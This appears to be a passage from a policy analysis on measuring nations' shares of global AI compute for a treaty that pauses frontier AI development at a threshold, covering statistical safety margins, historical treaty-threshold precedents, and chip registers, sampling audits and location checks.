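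This holds only when the chips move between a participant and a non-participant. If Malaysia and China were both inside the agreement, or both outside it, smuggling between them would not affect the participants' share. Estimators can therefore give less attention to such routes, but which routes matter can change when a country joins. If Malaysia joined and China did not, smuggling between them would start to affect the share.

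### How quickly a share goes out of date

All these figures describe a fast-growing stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that quarterly sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that they grew about sixfold. The stock itself grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to iXBT, so it is also doubling about every nine months.

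At this pace, chips that existed on a given date make up only half of the stock nine months later. If a country starts with a share s and receives a share m of all new compute, its share after t months is

m + (s − m) × 2^(−t/9)

The country's share moves from s towards m, covering half the remaining distance every nine months. The table below starts at the end of 2025, with the United States at 67% of the stock by location. In one case, the United States receives a constant 78% of new compute. In the other, that figure rises to 84% from July 2026, which would repeat the 6-point rise between 2025 and the first half of 2026. China starts at 8.9% of the stock and receives 5% of new compute.

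| Months after December 2025 | US, 78% of new compute | US, rising to 84% | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 71.1% | 71.1% | 7.4% |
| 9 | 72.5% | 73.8% | 6.9% |
| 12 | 73.6% | 75.9% | 6.5% |

The American share rises by more than 2 percentage points in the first three months, about as much as a 10% measurement error would change it. An estimate published a quarter late is therefore off by a similar amount even if every input was correct when collected. Later in the year, the estimate goes out of date more slowly if the American share of new compute stays constant, but only slightly more slowly if that share keeps rising.

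The 5% for China comes from other work by Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia supplies two thirds of the 25 million H100e that buyers might add this year, Huawei adds at most about 670,000. Smugglers might bring in another 280,000 to 690,000. Together, Huawei and smugglers would supply between 4% and 5.5% of new compute, so China's share would fall during 2026 even though its stock would grow by more than half.

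ChinaTalk's November figures imply a larger Chinese stock. If the rented pool of 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of China's compute supply, the whole supply is about 6 million, and 4.8 million of it is in China. That would be 10% to 12% of a world total of 40 to 50 million, compared with the 7% or so in the table. ChinaTalk asks readers to treat its figures as illustrative, and its estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November, largely because it had built a new model. Still, the difference of almost 2 million H100e is larger than Epoch AI's interval for all smuggling through 2025, and it shows how soon a band estimated for one date can become unreliable for the next.

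The projected American share depends less on the growth rate than on the American share of new compute. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Using 3.3 instead of 2.5 would raise the American share after a year from 73.6% to 74.7%, whereas raising the American share of new compute to 84% would bring it to 75.9%.

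Some errors come from combining figures with different dates. For example, a reader could easily, in good faith, divide the 1.86 million for China by the world total of 15 million that Epoch AI gave in January 2026, which produces 12.4% instead of 8.9%.

Longer-term forecasts differ even on whether the American share will rise or fall. Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, Europe just over 5% and other countries about 11%, which leaves slightly less than 70% for the United States. It measures compute in gigawatts, which makes China's share look larger, but it also forecasts that large projects in the Gulf, India and South Korea will go ahead. If American data centers kept receiving 78% or more of new compute, the American share would end up nearer 80%.

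Shares by use can change even faster. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. The cancellation lowered China's share of world compute by use by between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points, depending on whether the chips were H100s or Blackwells, even though no chips were moved.

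## When an estimate is good enough to declare a threshold crossed

Estimators can report a national share as a range, but a treaty body must give a yes-or-no answer on whether participants hold the threshold share T. It can err by declaring the threshold crossed when they hold less than T, or by not declaring it crossed when they hold at least T.

Declaring the threshold crossed too early harms participants, who stop developing frontier AI while the countries outside have more compute than anyone thought. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at only about six months, so the United States could quickly lose that lead in a pause that wrongly left China's compute out of account. Leaving the agreement may also be slow. The *Paris Agreement* lets a state withdraw only after three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. An AI treaty with the same clause could hold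 its members to a mistaken pause for four years.

Declaring the threshold crossed too late harms everyone, including people in countries that never joined, because frontier development continues everywhere while the treaty body waits. The states that joined first also lose the benefit they joined for.

The two mistakes are not equally likely, because non-participants can bring about an early declaration by hiding chips.

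### The safety margin

Product inspectors have the same problem when they measure something close to a legal limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, explains how to set a safety margin, which it calls a guard band. Applied to a compute share, the rule is to declare the threshold crossed only if

Ŝ − z × u ≥ T

Here Ŝ is the estimated share and u is its standard error, roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true share. The treaty body chooses z according to how sure it wants to be. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true share is at least T is Φ((Ŝ − T) / u), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

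One of the guide's examples is a metal container that must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. A test estimates that it can withstand 509.7 kilopascals, with a standard error of 8.6. The result is 2.3 standard errors above the limit, so there is a 99% chance that the container met the requirement.

This table applies the guide's values of z to a threshold of 80% and a standard error of 2 percentage points:

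| Required confidence | z | Safety margin | Lowest estimate that counts as 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.7 points | 81.7% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.6 points | 82.6% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 3.3 points | 83.3% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.7 points | 84.7% |

Without a margin, the treaty body would declare as soon as the estimate reached T. OIML calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", and notes that the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. A margin makes early declarations rarer but late ones more common.

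The right z depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that declaring too early costs E, that waiting when the threshold has been met costs L, and that the chance that participants really hold T is p. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E and waiting has an expected cost of p × L, so declaring is better when

p ≥ E / (E + L)

If declaring early would do 19 times as much harm as declaring late, the treaty body should wait for 95% confidence that the threshold has been crossed. If the harms are equal, it needs only 50% confidence and no margin. If declaring late would do four times as much harm, 20% is enough, and with a standard error of 2 points the body should declare an 80% threshold crossed when the estimate reaches 78.3%. States that fear AI most will set L, the harm from declaring late, high, and states that fear losing a race will do the same with E, the harm from declaring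 early. Nobody can measure either harm, so drafters would have to negotiate z, the margin in standard errors, and write it into the treaty. If they left it open, each state could argue for whichever value gave the answer it wanted.

The margin also delays the declaration that a threshold has been crossed. In the projection for 2026, the American share by location rises by about 4 percentage points in six months. At that rate, a group would need nearly five months to cover a 3.3-point margin.

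Nuclear material accounting shows how much precision it takes to keep both false alarms and missed detections rare. At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors compare the amount calculated from the records with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Measurement error alone produces some difference, so they investigate only when it exceeds a multiple of its standard error. With a multiple of 1.64, about one honest plant in twenty would set off a false alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. To detect a loss of that size 95% of the time, the alarm level must also be at least 1.64 standard errors below 8 kilograms. The standard error can therefore be at most 8 / 3.3, or about 2.4 kilograms. For a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, that is 0.03% of the annual total.

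The same calculation applies to a compute share. If the estimate has a standard error of 2 points and the treaty body requires 95% confidence, participants would need a true share of 86.6% for the body to have a 95% chance of declaring an 80% threshold crossed.

The formula assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but China's uncertainty range is lopsided. On the published figures for the end of 2025, all countries except China held 91.1% of the world's compute, with a 90% interval of 86.7% to 93.1%. Treating that interval as a bell curve gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a lower limit of 87.9%, more than a point above the published limit. The formula would therefore count a threshold of 87% as crossed even though the published interval extends below it. A treaty body that has the full results of a Monte Carlo simulation should instead check whether at least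 95% of the simulated shares are above T.

OIML also assumes that whoever made the measurement has already corrected every known one-sided error, such as any shortfall in what Chinese owners disclose. A margin calculated from random error would not cover that shortfall.

### Testing four thresholds

Epoch AI's import data put 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. Chips older than that add little, so these are close to shares of today's stock by location. The table shows how far each possible group of participants is above or below four thresholds, in percentage points:

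| Participants | Share | 50% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | +22 | −3 | −8 | −18 |
| United States and China | 82% | +32 | +7 | +2 | −8 |
| Everyone except China | 90% | +40 | +15 | +10 | 0 |
| Everyone except the United States | 28% | −22 | −47 | −52 | −62 |

The United States alone holds well over 50% of global AI compute, so no group of countries can reach 50% without it. A treaty threshold of 50% would therefore be met exactly when the United States joined. Drafters could write US membership into the text as the condition and would not need to count chips.

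The treaty body could declare the threshold crossed at 95% confidence if the standard error were no larger than the gap divided by 1.64. The last column shows how far non-participants' compute would have to exceed the estimate to bring the participants' share down to the threshold.

| Participants | Threshold | Gap | Largest standard error | Extra compute outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 22 points | 13.4 points | 157% |
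| Everyone except China | 80% | 10 points | 6.1 points | 125% |
| United States and China | 75% | 7 points | 4.3 points | 52% |
| United States and China | 80% | 2 points | 1.2 points | 14% |
| Everyone except China | 90% | 0 points | none | 0% |

Every row uses the same data, which are good enough for the first three. An estimator could misjudge the compute outside the agreement by half and still correctly conclude that the United States and China together hold at least 75% of global AI compute.

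Whether an estimate is good enough to declare that the United States and China have crossed an 80% threshold depends on how much confidence the treaty requires. Suppose that the ratio of their compute to everyone else's has a standard error of 10%. At an estimated share of 82%, that is about 1.5 percentage points, so the chance that the two countries hold at least 80% is about 91%. The pause would start if the treaty required 90% confidence, but not if it required 95%.

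Smuggling makes this case easier. If customs records placed smuggled chips in Malaysia when they were in China, correcting the error raises the participants' share, because China is a participant. In the extreme case where the records missed all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate, the two countries would hold about 84% of a world total of 30 million H100e, enough to pass at 95% confidence. The same correction would lower the combined share of all countries except China from 90% to about 88%.

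### Why 90% depends on smuggled chips

If everyone except China joined the agreement and their estimated share of global AI compute were exactly 90%, the treaty body would have an even chance of being wrong in declaring the threshold crossed, however small the standard error. The more detailed estimate for the end of 2025 is slightly higher, at 91.1%, but that alone does not establish that the threshold has been crossed.

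If the others are to have 90% of the 21 million H100e, China can hold at most 2.1 million. Its legal purchases and domestic chips come to about 1.2 million, so the threshold is met only if smugglers brought in fewer than about 900,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled compute runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and a lognormal curve fitted to it gives about a 70% chance that the number is below 900,000. The wider interval, from 200,000 to 1.9 million, gives almost the same chance.

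If a treaty body declared the threshold crossed without a safety margin, it would start the pause with a 30% chance of being wrong. To declare at 95% confidence, it would need evidence that lowered the upper bound of the smuggling estimate from 1.6 million to about 900,000 H100e. Settling the argument about Huawei's output would not be enough. If the US Commerce Department's low count of Ascend chips were right, China could hold nearly 1.3 million smuggled H100e without passing 10%, but the chance that the threshold had been met would rise only to about 89%.

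Waiting might not help either, because the projection for the end of 2026 would put the others well past 90%, but ChinaTalk's November figures would leave them at or below it.

### Choosing a threshold with room on both sides

Drafters can do little to reduce the standard error before a treaty exists, but they can choose the threshold, T. A threshold of 77% is 5 points from both the United States' share (72%) and the combined share of the United States and China (82%), so a standard error of up to 3 points would be small enough to tell them apart. At 85%, the group of all countries except China would only just pass if China's share were 15%, the upper end of the wider band. At 90%, it would not pass.

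These gaps change over time. The United States was projected to hold 74% to 76% of the stock by the end of 2026, so it could cross a 75% threshold without any other state joining. If drafters set T at 77% to exclude that case, the United States might reach 77% a year later.

The gaps are also wide only if the other countries join at the same time. Their 18 points are spread across many states, which would probably ratify one by one. The total would then rise in small steps and could easily land just short of the threshold or just past it. In that case, the treaty body could wait for the next ratification, which might be quicker than improving the data.

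### The same case by ownership and by use

So far every group's share has been a share by location. The next table repeats the case of everyone except China, with a threshold of 90%, for the end of 2025:

| How chips count as Chinese | China's share | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | Just under 95% |
| Owned by Chinese companies, with smuggled chips | 9% | 91% |
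| Used by Chinese companies, with smuggled and rented chips | 11–13% | 87–89% |

The result changes from a clear yes to a probable no, although the chips are all in the same places. The difference of 6 to 8 points is larger than the safety margin for any of the groups above.

Counting chips by who uses them would be too strict here. The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would all be in participating countries and subject to the pause, but counting them as China's could prevent the pause from starting.

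Whether the United States alone meets a 75% threshold also depends on whether compute is counted by location or by ownership. The country was 3 points short by location in mid-2026, but held at least 77% by ownership at the end of 2025. If a treaty didn't specify the method, one member could claim that the pause had begun while another denied it.

### The 2015 recount of the world's ships

In at least one earlier treaty, whether a share threshold had been met depended on a data error. The Ballast Water Management Convention, which limits the spread of species carried in ships' ballast tanks, was to take effect 12 months after at least 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage had joined. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, kept the count, which stood at 44 states with 32.89% of the tonnage in October 2015.

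Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana joined in November. Tonnage figures that IMO released on 16 December suggested that the total had passed 35% "by a very small margin" (IMO, 2015). Industry sources put the margin as low as 0.02% to 0.03% (Seatrade Maritime News, 2015).

IMO had compiled those figures to calculate its members' financial contributions, and tight deadlines had left some unverified. Some parties had also gained or lost ships since June. The secretary-general therefore asked for a complete check of the tonnage on the dates when the three states joined.

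In January 2016, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* put the total at no more than 34.56%. The final figure was 34.35%, according to Navigator Magazine's *Verification of tonnage figures for BWM Convention completed* (2016).

The data error was about 0.7 points, or 2% of the total. Without the recount, the treaty would have taken effect on 24 November 2016, more than nine months before it actually did, on 8 September 2017. The earlier date is a year after Indonesia joined, according to the deposit dates in the United Nations' *International Convention for the control and management of ship's ballast water* (2004), so it was apparently Indonesia's fleet that seemed to carry the total past 35%. Under the safety-margin rule, a lead of 0.03 points would have justified a declaration only if the standard error had been below 0.02 points. The real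 error was more than 30 times that size, even though ships are large, registered and insured.

Businesses bore part of the cost of the confusion. IMCA's *IN 1293* (2016), a notice to marine contractors, corrected reports from the end of 2015 that the 12-month countdown had begun. Most ships needed treatment equipment, so owners who believed the reports had reason to buy it sooner than necessary.

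Belgium's accession in March 2016 brought the total to 34.82%, according to IMO (2016). Finland triggered the treaty on 8 September, when IMO (2016) announced 52 parties with 35.1441%. Chambers, in *Finnish ballast water convention approval to trigger global ratification*, expected Finland's 0.14% to bring the total to 35.01%. The announced total was 0.13 points higher, so the newer data added almost as much as Finland's whole fleet. If Finland's share was still 0.14%, the other 51 parties already had almost exactly 35.00% before it joined.

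IMO announced the result without a safety margin. A mistake then would have mattered much less than the one in 2015, because Panama, then the world's largest ship registry, joined six weeks later and raised the total far above 35%.

### Old emissions data in the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement avoided a recount by fixing its emissions data in advance. Under Article 21, the agreement could take effect only after states with "at least an estimated 55 per cent" of global emissions had joined. The article defines the global total as the latest amounts states had reported by 12 December 2015, the day they adopted the agreement. The official table of emissions is in UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*.

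Many of the table's entries were old. China's figure, 20.09% of the total, used emissions from 2005, and India's, 4.10%, used emissions from 2000. The figures for Guatemala, Tanzania and Trinidad and Tobago were from 1990, and five countries had no figure. The table also leaves out emissions from land use and forestry, and a note says that its total "does not represent an accurate estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions".

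The Paris Agreement crossed its threshold quickly. By 21 September 2016, about 60 countries with 47.5% of emissions had joined, as Nuclear Engineering International (2016) reported. Two weeks later, 72 countries with 56.75% had joined, according to DW's *UN* (2016). The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* status page dates the crossing to 5 October, and the agreement took effect on 4 November.

China's emissions show how large the data errors were. The table gives 7.47 billion tons, while China's official figure for 2017 was 11.55 billion, according to Reuters' *China says greenhouse gas emissions hit 13 billion tons in 2021*. Putting the newer figure in the table, and leaving every other country's alone, adds about 4.1 billion tons both to the participants' emissions and to the total of 37.2 billion, because China had already joined:

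| Date in 2016 | Official share | Share with China's 2017 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 47.5% | 53% |
| 5 October | 56.75% | 61% |

An error of 55% in the largest emitter's figure would not have changed either answer. With China corrected, emissions outside the agreement would have had to be 28% higher than in the table to bring the October share down to 55%. That is unlikely, since the figures for Russia and Japan, the two largest emitters still outside, were from 2013. In shipping, an error of 2% in the total was enough to reverse the result because the estimate was close to the threshold.

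In an AI treaty, a fixed table would prevent anyone from reopening the count, and no state could change the result afterwards by hiding chips or buying more. But states would have a reason to hide or buy chips before the cut-off date, and the table would go out of date far faster than one for emissions. The Paris Agreement reached its threshold nearly ten months after it was adopted. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates, a ten-month-old table of AI compute would cover less than half of the world's stock.

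An AI treaty could set the method, unit and data sources in advance and update the numbers on scheduled dates. The IMO normally receives tonnage data twice a year and uses the 31 December figures for treaty purposes. For AI compute, one update a year would be too few, because the American share could change by 7 to 9 percentage points between updates.

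## Reporting and inspection that could narrow the error

The largest errors in national shares come from chips that nobody outside a few companies has listed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Most designs for AI agreements would replace such estimates with lists. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors and six would track chip production.

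Each measure would reduce a different error. The times in this table are estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024:

| Measure | Error it would reduce | Time to design and implement |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Unknown owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | False declarations | Under 1 year |
| Inspecting chip factories | Disputed production figures | Under 1 year |
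| Monitoring what enters and leaves data centers | Chips moved after a count | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by signal timing | Chips diverted after a legal sale | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-proof devices attached to chips | Faked location reports | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of these estimates. They also assume that governments worldwide would show the kind of political will that the United States showed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. An estimate of "under 1 year" therefore means that nothing new needs to be invented, and governments acting with less urgency would take longer.

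### Registers of declared chips

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 proposes the most detailed register. Each state would list every cluster larger than 16 H100e within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update the list at least every 90 days. Each entry would give the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and the connections between them. States would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

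For the countries that joined, a register like this would record chip types and locations. Anyone could then recalculate the total under a different definition of H100e, and estimators wouldn't need to trace servers there through customs data. The register would still go out of date, because the American share by location could rise by about 2 percentage points in 90 days at the pace projected for 2026.

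The draft's main text sets the 120-day deadline for all clusters, but an appendix describes a slower search. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would need up to two years to find all clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. This last stage matters little for a share threshold, because even 2,000 undiscovered clusters of 100 H100e would make up only 1% of a world total of 20 million H100e.

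### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centers. They point out that a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Inspecting every data center would be slow and politically difficult, because most contain no AI chips and some run classified government networks. Chip factories are easier to watch, because fewer than 20 of them make the most advanced AI chips.

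Factory records can also be used to measure the compute of countries that never joined. A complete record of production gives the world total, A + B. Subtracting the chips that participants have registered gives an upper limit on B, without inspections in non-participating countries. If factories worldwide had shipped 30 million H100e and participants had registered 24 million, B could be at most 6 million and the participants' share would be at least 80%. This method counts scrapped chips and participants' unregistered chips as part of B, so those errors delay the pause instead of starting it too early.

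The method fails for chips made in a country that stays outside the treaty. If China doesn't join, the world total will still depend on an estimate of Huawei's output, and too low an estimate would make B too small.

Under the draft agreement, monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic and memory chips to the installation of the finished product in a data center. Production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not track. Taiwan, where manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips designed outside China, might not be able to join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

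Tracking only new chips would leave existing ones unlocated, but the resulting error in national shares would shrink as the total stock grew. Scher and colleagues consider this gap unacceptable because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever fraction of the stock they are. That is right for a ban on large training runs, but a share threshold depends on the fraction. Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about 6 percentage points wide as a share of the world total, 21 million H100e. If the stock kept doubling every nine months and every new chip were tracked, the same uncertainty would span only about 1.6 points after 18 months.

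### Testing a declaration by sampling

Inspectors don't have to find every chip on a register to test it. Scher and Thiergart propose that they look for a random sample. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f). For f = 1%, n is 299 checks.

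| Fraction missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If inspectors check a sample of 300 declared chips and find them all, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the declared chips are missing. The size of the register barely affects this result, provided it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks test a list of 5 million chips about as well as a list of 50,000.

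That is precise enough for a treaty threshold. Suppose participants declare 80% of the world's compute, but 1% of what they declared is missing. If the missing chips no longer exist, the participants' true share is 79.8%. If the chips are in a non-participating country, it is 79.2%.

Even a small random sample of chips can require inspectors to visit nearly every site. Suppose a register lists 100 equally large data centers, one of which is empty. Checking 300 chips drawn at random from the whole register would detect the missing chips 95% of the time, but inspectors would have to visit about 95 sites. If they instead checked 30 chips at each of ten randomly chosen sites to reduce travel, they would have only a 10% chance of choosing the empty one.

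Inspectors also have to choose the sample after the state has submitted its register, and give little warning. Otherwise the state could move chips to the sites being inspected. Serial numbers alone are not enough, because someone can copy them or, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, move the labels to other servers. A cryptographic key inside each chip would be harder to copy.

Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. If 0.5% of declared chips are legitimately in transit or under repair and the register doesn't show it, a sample of 300 will contain at least one of them 78% of the time. A treaty body should therefore use the number of chips missing from the sample to estimate the total missing, and should not treat a single missing chip as proof of cheating.

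Sampling a register tests only the chips listed on it. Suppose a state has 500,000 chips and declares 400,000, all of which are at their registered locations. Even if inspectors check all 400,000, they will find no errors and will not discover the other 100,000.

To find undeclared chips, auditors could start from a manufacturer's sales records. Scher and colleagues propose comparing registers with these records, and suggest that international inspectors could check limited samples of the records. Suppose auditors drew 600 chips from Nvidia's records of sales outside China, giving faster chips a proportionally higher chance of selection, and failed to find 30 of them. They would estimate that 5% of this compute is missing. If the same share were missing from the roughly 13 million H100e of Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2025, the missing compute would be 650,000 H100e, with a 95%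 upper limit of about 880,000.

That upper limit would be low enough to matter, because countries other than China would together meet a 90% threshold only if smugglers had brought fewer than about 900,000 H100e into China, and Epoch AI's interval goes up to 1.6 million. A few hundred well-chosen checks could therefore do more to settle the question than refining the smuggling models. The obstacle is that auditors would need Nvidia's records and its customers' permission to inspect. Each customer who refused would add to the number of missing chips and raise the upper limit.

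### Chips that report their own location

A chip's replies to a server could also help to prove where the chip is. In the simplest design, the server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

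Location checks of this kind could have exposed the rack of Blackwell chips that Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia and later turned up in Shanghai. But they are too imprecise to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait, which would matter if only one of the two countries had joined the treaty.

The main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could have a device in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the chip would protect it from a government with physical access. They propose enclosing existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor. Developing the case would take one to two years, and mass-producing and fitting it would take another year.

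Scher and colleagues also consider adding location tracking to chips through software updates, perhaps bundled with security fixes. Owners could decline the update, but if a group of chips stopped responding, inspectors would at least know where to look first.

### What the six layers of verification can count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence that a state is keeping to an AI agreement. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

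| Layer | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure things such as power use | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Accomplices may lie successfully |
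| National intelligence | Other countries find it hard to verify |

Baker and colleagues believe that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. But they focus mainly on rules about what large numbers of chips do, such as which models a company trains, while a share threshold requires only a count of chips. Network devices and power sensors provide information only about the chips they are attached to, and a state with a secret data center won't let anyone attach them there.

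Power sensors can still reveal extra chips at a declared site. Servers holding 10,000 declared H100s draw at most about 12.8 MW in total. If inspectors measured 16 MW at the servers, the site would need at least 2,500 undeclared H100s to account for the difference. Scher and Thiergart warn that this comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

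The three layers that rely on people are the most useful for finding undeclared chips, and Baker and colleagues expect these layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. They think states could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Neither group of layers would directly give a figure for a country's compute. A whistleblower, for example, may reveal one hidden site without knowing whether there are others.

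Koopmanschap and Barten find a similar emphasis in the proposals they reviewed, which concentrate on keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules and pay less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Those last two tasks come first for a pause that starts at a set share of compute.

### Measuring before the agreement takes effect

Nearly all of these measures begin only when an agreement takes effect, but a share threshold has to be measured before then.

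The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how some monitoring can begin before a treaty enters into force. States adopted it in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several required states have not ratified it. Its preparatory commission already operates a worldwide network of monitoring stations, though on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. An AI agreement could set up a similar commission at signature, with authority to collect registers from states as they join and to inspect them immediately.

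National governments could start collecting data before a treaty exists. The European Union, for example, could add the number and type of AI chips to its existing data center reports. Scher and colleagues suggest that authorities should be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e before an agreement begins. In their example of how an agreement might develop, the United States and China first exchange confidential annual reports that include data center locations and capacities, and other countries later adopt the same format.

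Manufacturers' records are the most valuable early source because they cover buyers in countries that may never join. Scher and colleagues list the companies whose sales records would be needed, including Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, and server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Governments could require the companies in their own jurisdictions to preserve these records now. If Nvidia and the server makers supplied serial numbers and destinations, an auditor could carry out the 600-chip test before any state ratified the treaty. Huawei's records would probably be unavailable unless China took part.

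The United States could also require location checks through its own export rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require them on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to report any chips they learned had been diverted. The bill will lapse if it is not law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

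The bill's 180 days are much shorter than the two to four years that Scher and Thiergart estimate, but the two periods probably refer to different levels of security. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that weaker mechanisms could be ready within months, while ones that withstand governments would take two to five years. A weak check would still hinder commercial smugglers. Even a strong check would cover only exported American chips, so it would miss Huawei's chips and American chips that stay in the country. The results would go to the Commerce Department, so other states would have to accept American figures or negotiate access to the data.

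### Commercial and military secrecy

Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, and acknowledge that these may stop verification before technical limits do.

Chip makers treat their customer lists as trade secrets, and cloud companies may not want rivals to know how much capacity they have. A treaty body needs only national totals and a way to test them, so an independent auditor could hold the records, draw the samples and publish only the number of chips it failed to find. In a country where one company owns most of the compute, the national total would still reveal roughly how much that company has. The largest American companies would lose little secrecy, because Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their holdings.

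Governments may also fear that a chip designed to report its location contains a hidden back door. An auditor's promise of confidentiality doesn't address this fear. Scher and Thiergart say that the countries involved would have to test the design until they all trusted it, which is one reason they expect secure new chips to take at least two years. Counting chips in person avoids this problem but requires access to the buildings that hold them.

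Military sites are the hardest case, since a register with coordinates could serve as a target list. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless exchanged coordinates and diagrams of their strategic weapons sites under the START I treaty of 1991, through a classified side agreement. For AI data centers, the draft agreement would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring. Counting chips is also less intrusive than checking how they are used, because inspectors don't need to see code, data or models.

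A treaty could let participants keep some chips off the register, as long as those chips didn't count towards their share. Suppose participants hold 80 units of compute, others hold 20, and the participants withhold 4 of their units for military reasons. If the treaty body left those 4 units out of the calculation, the measured share would be 79.2%. If it calculated B by subtracting registered chips from world production, the 4 units would be counted in B and the share would be 76%. Both figures are below the true 80%, so withholding chips could only delay the pause. A participant that wanted to delay the pause could abuse the exemption, so the treaty would have to limit how much each participant could withhold.
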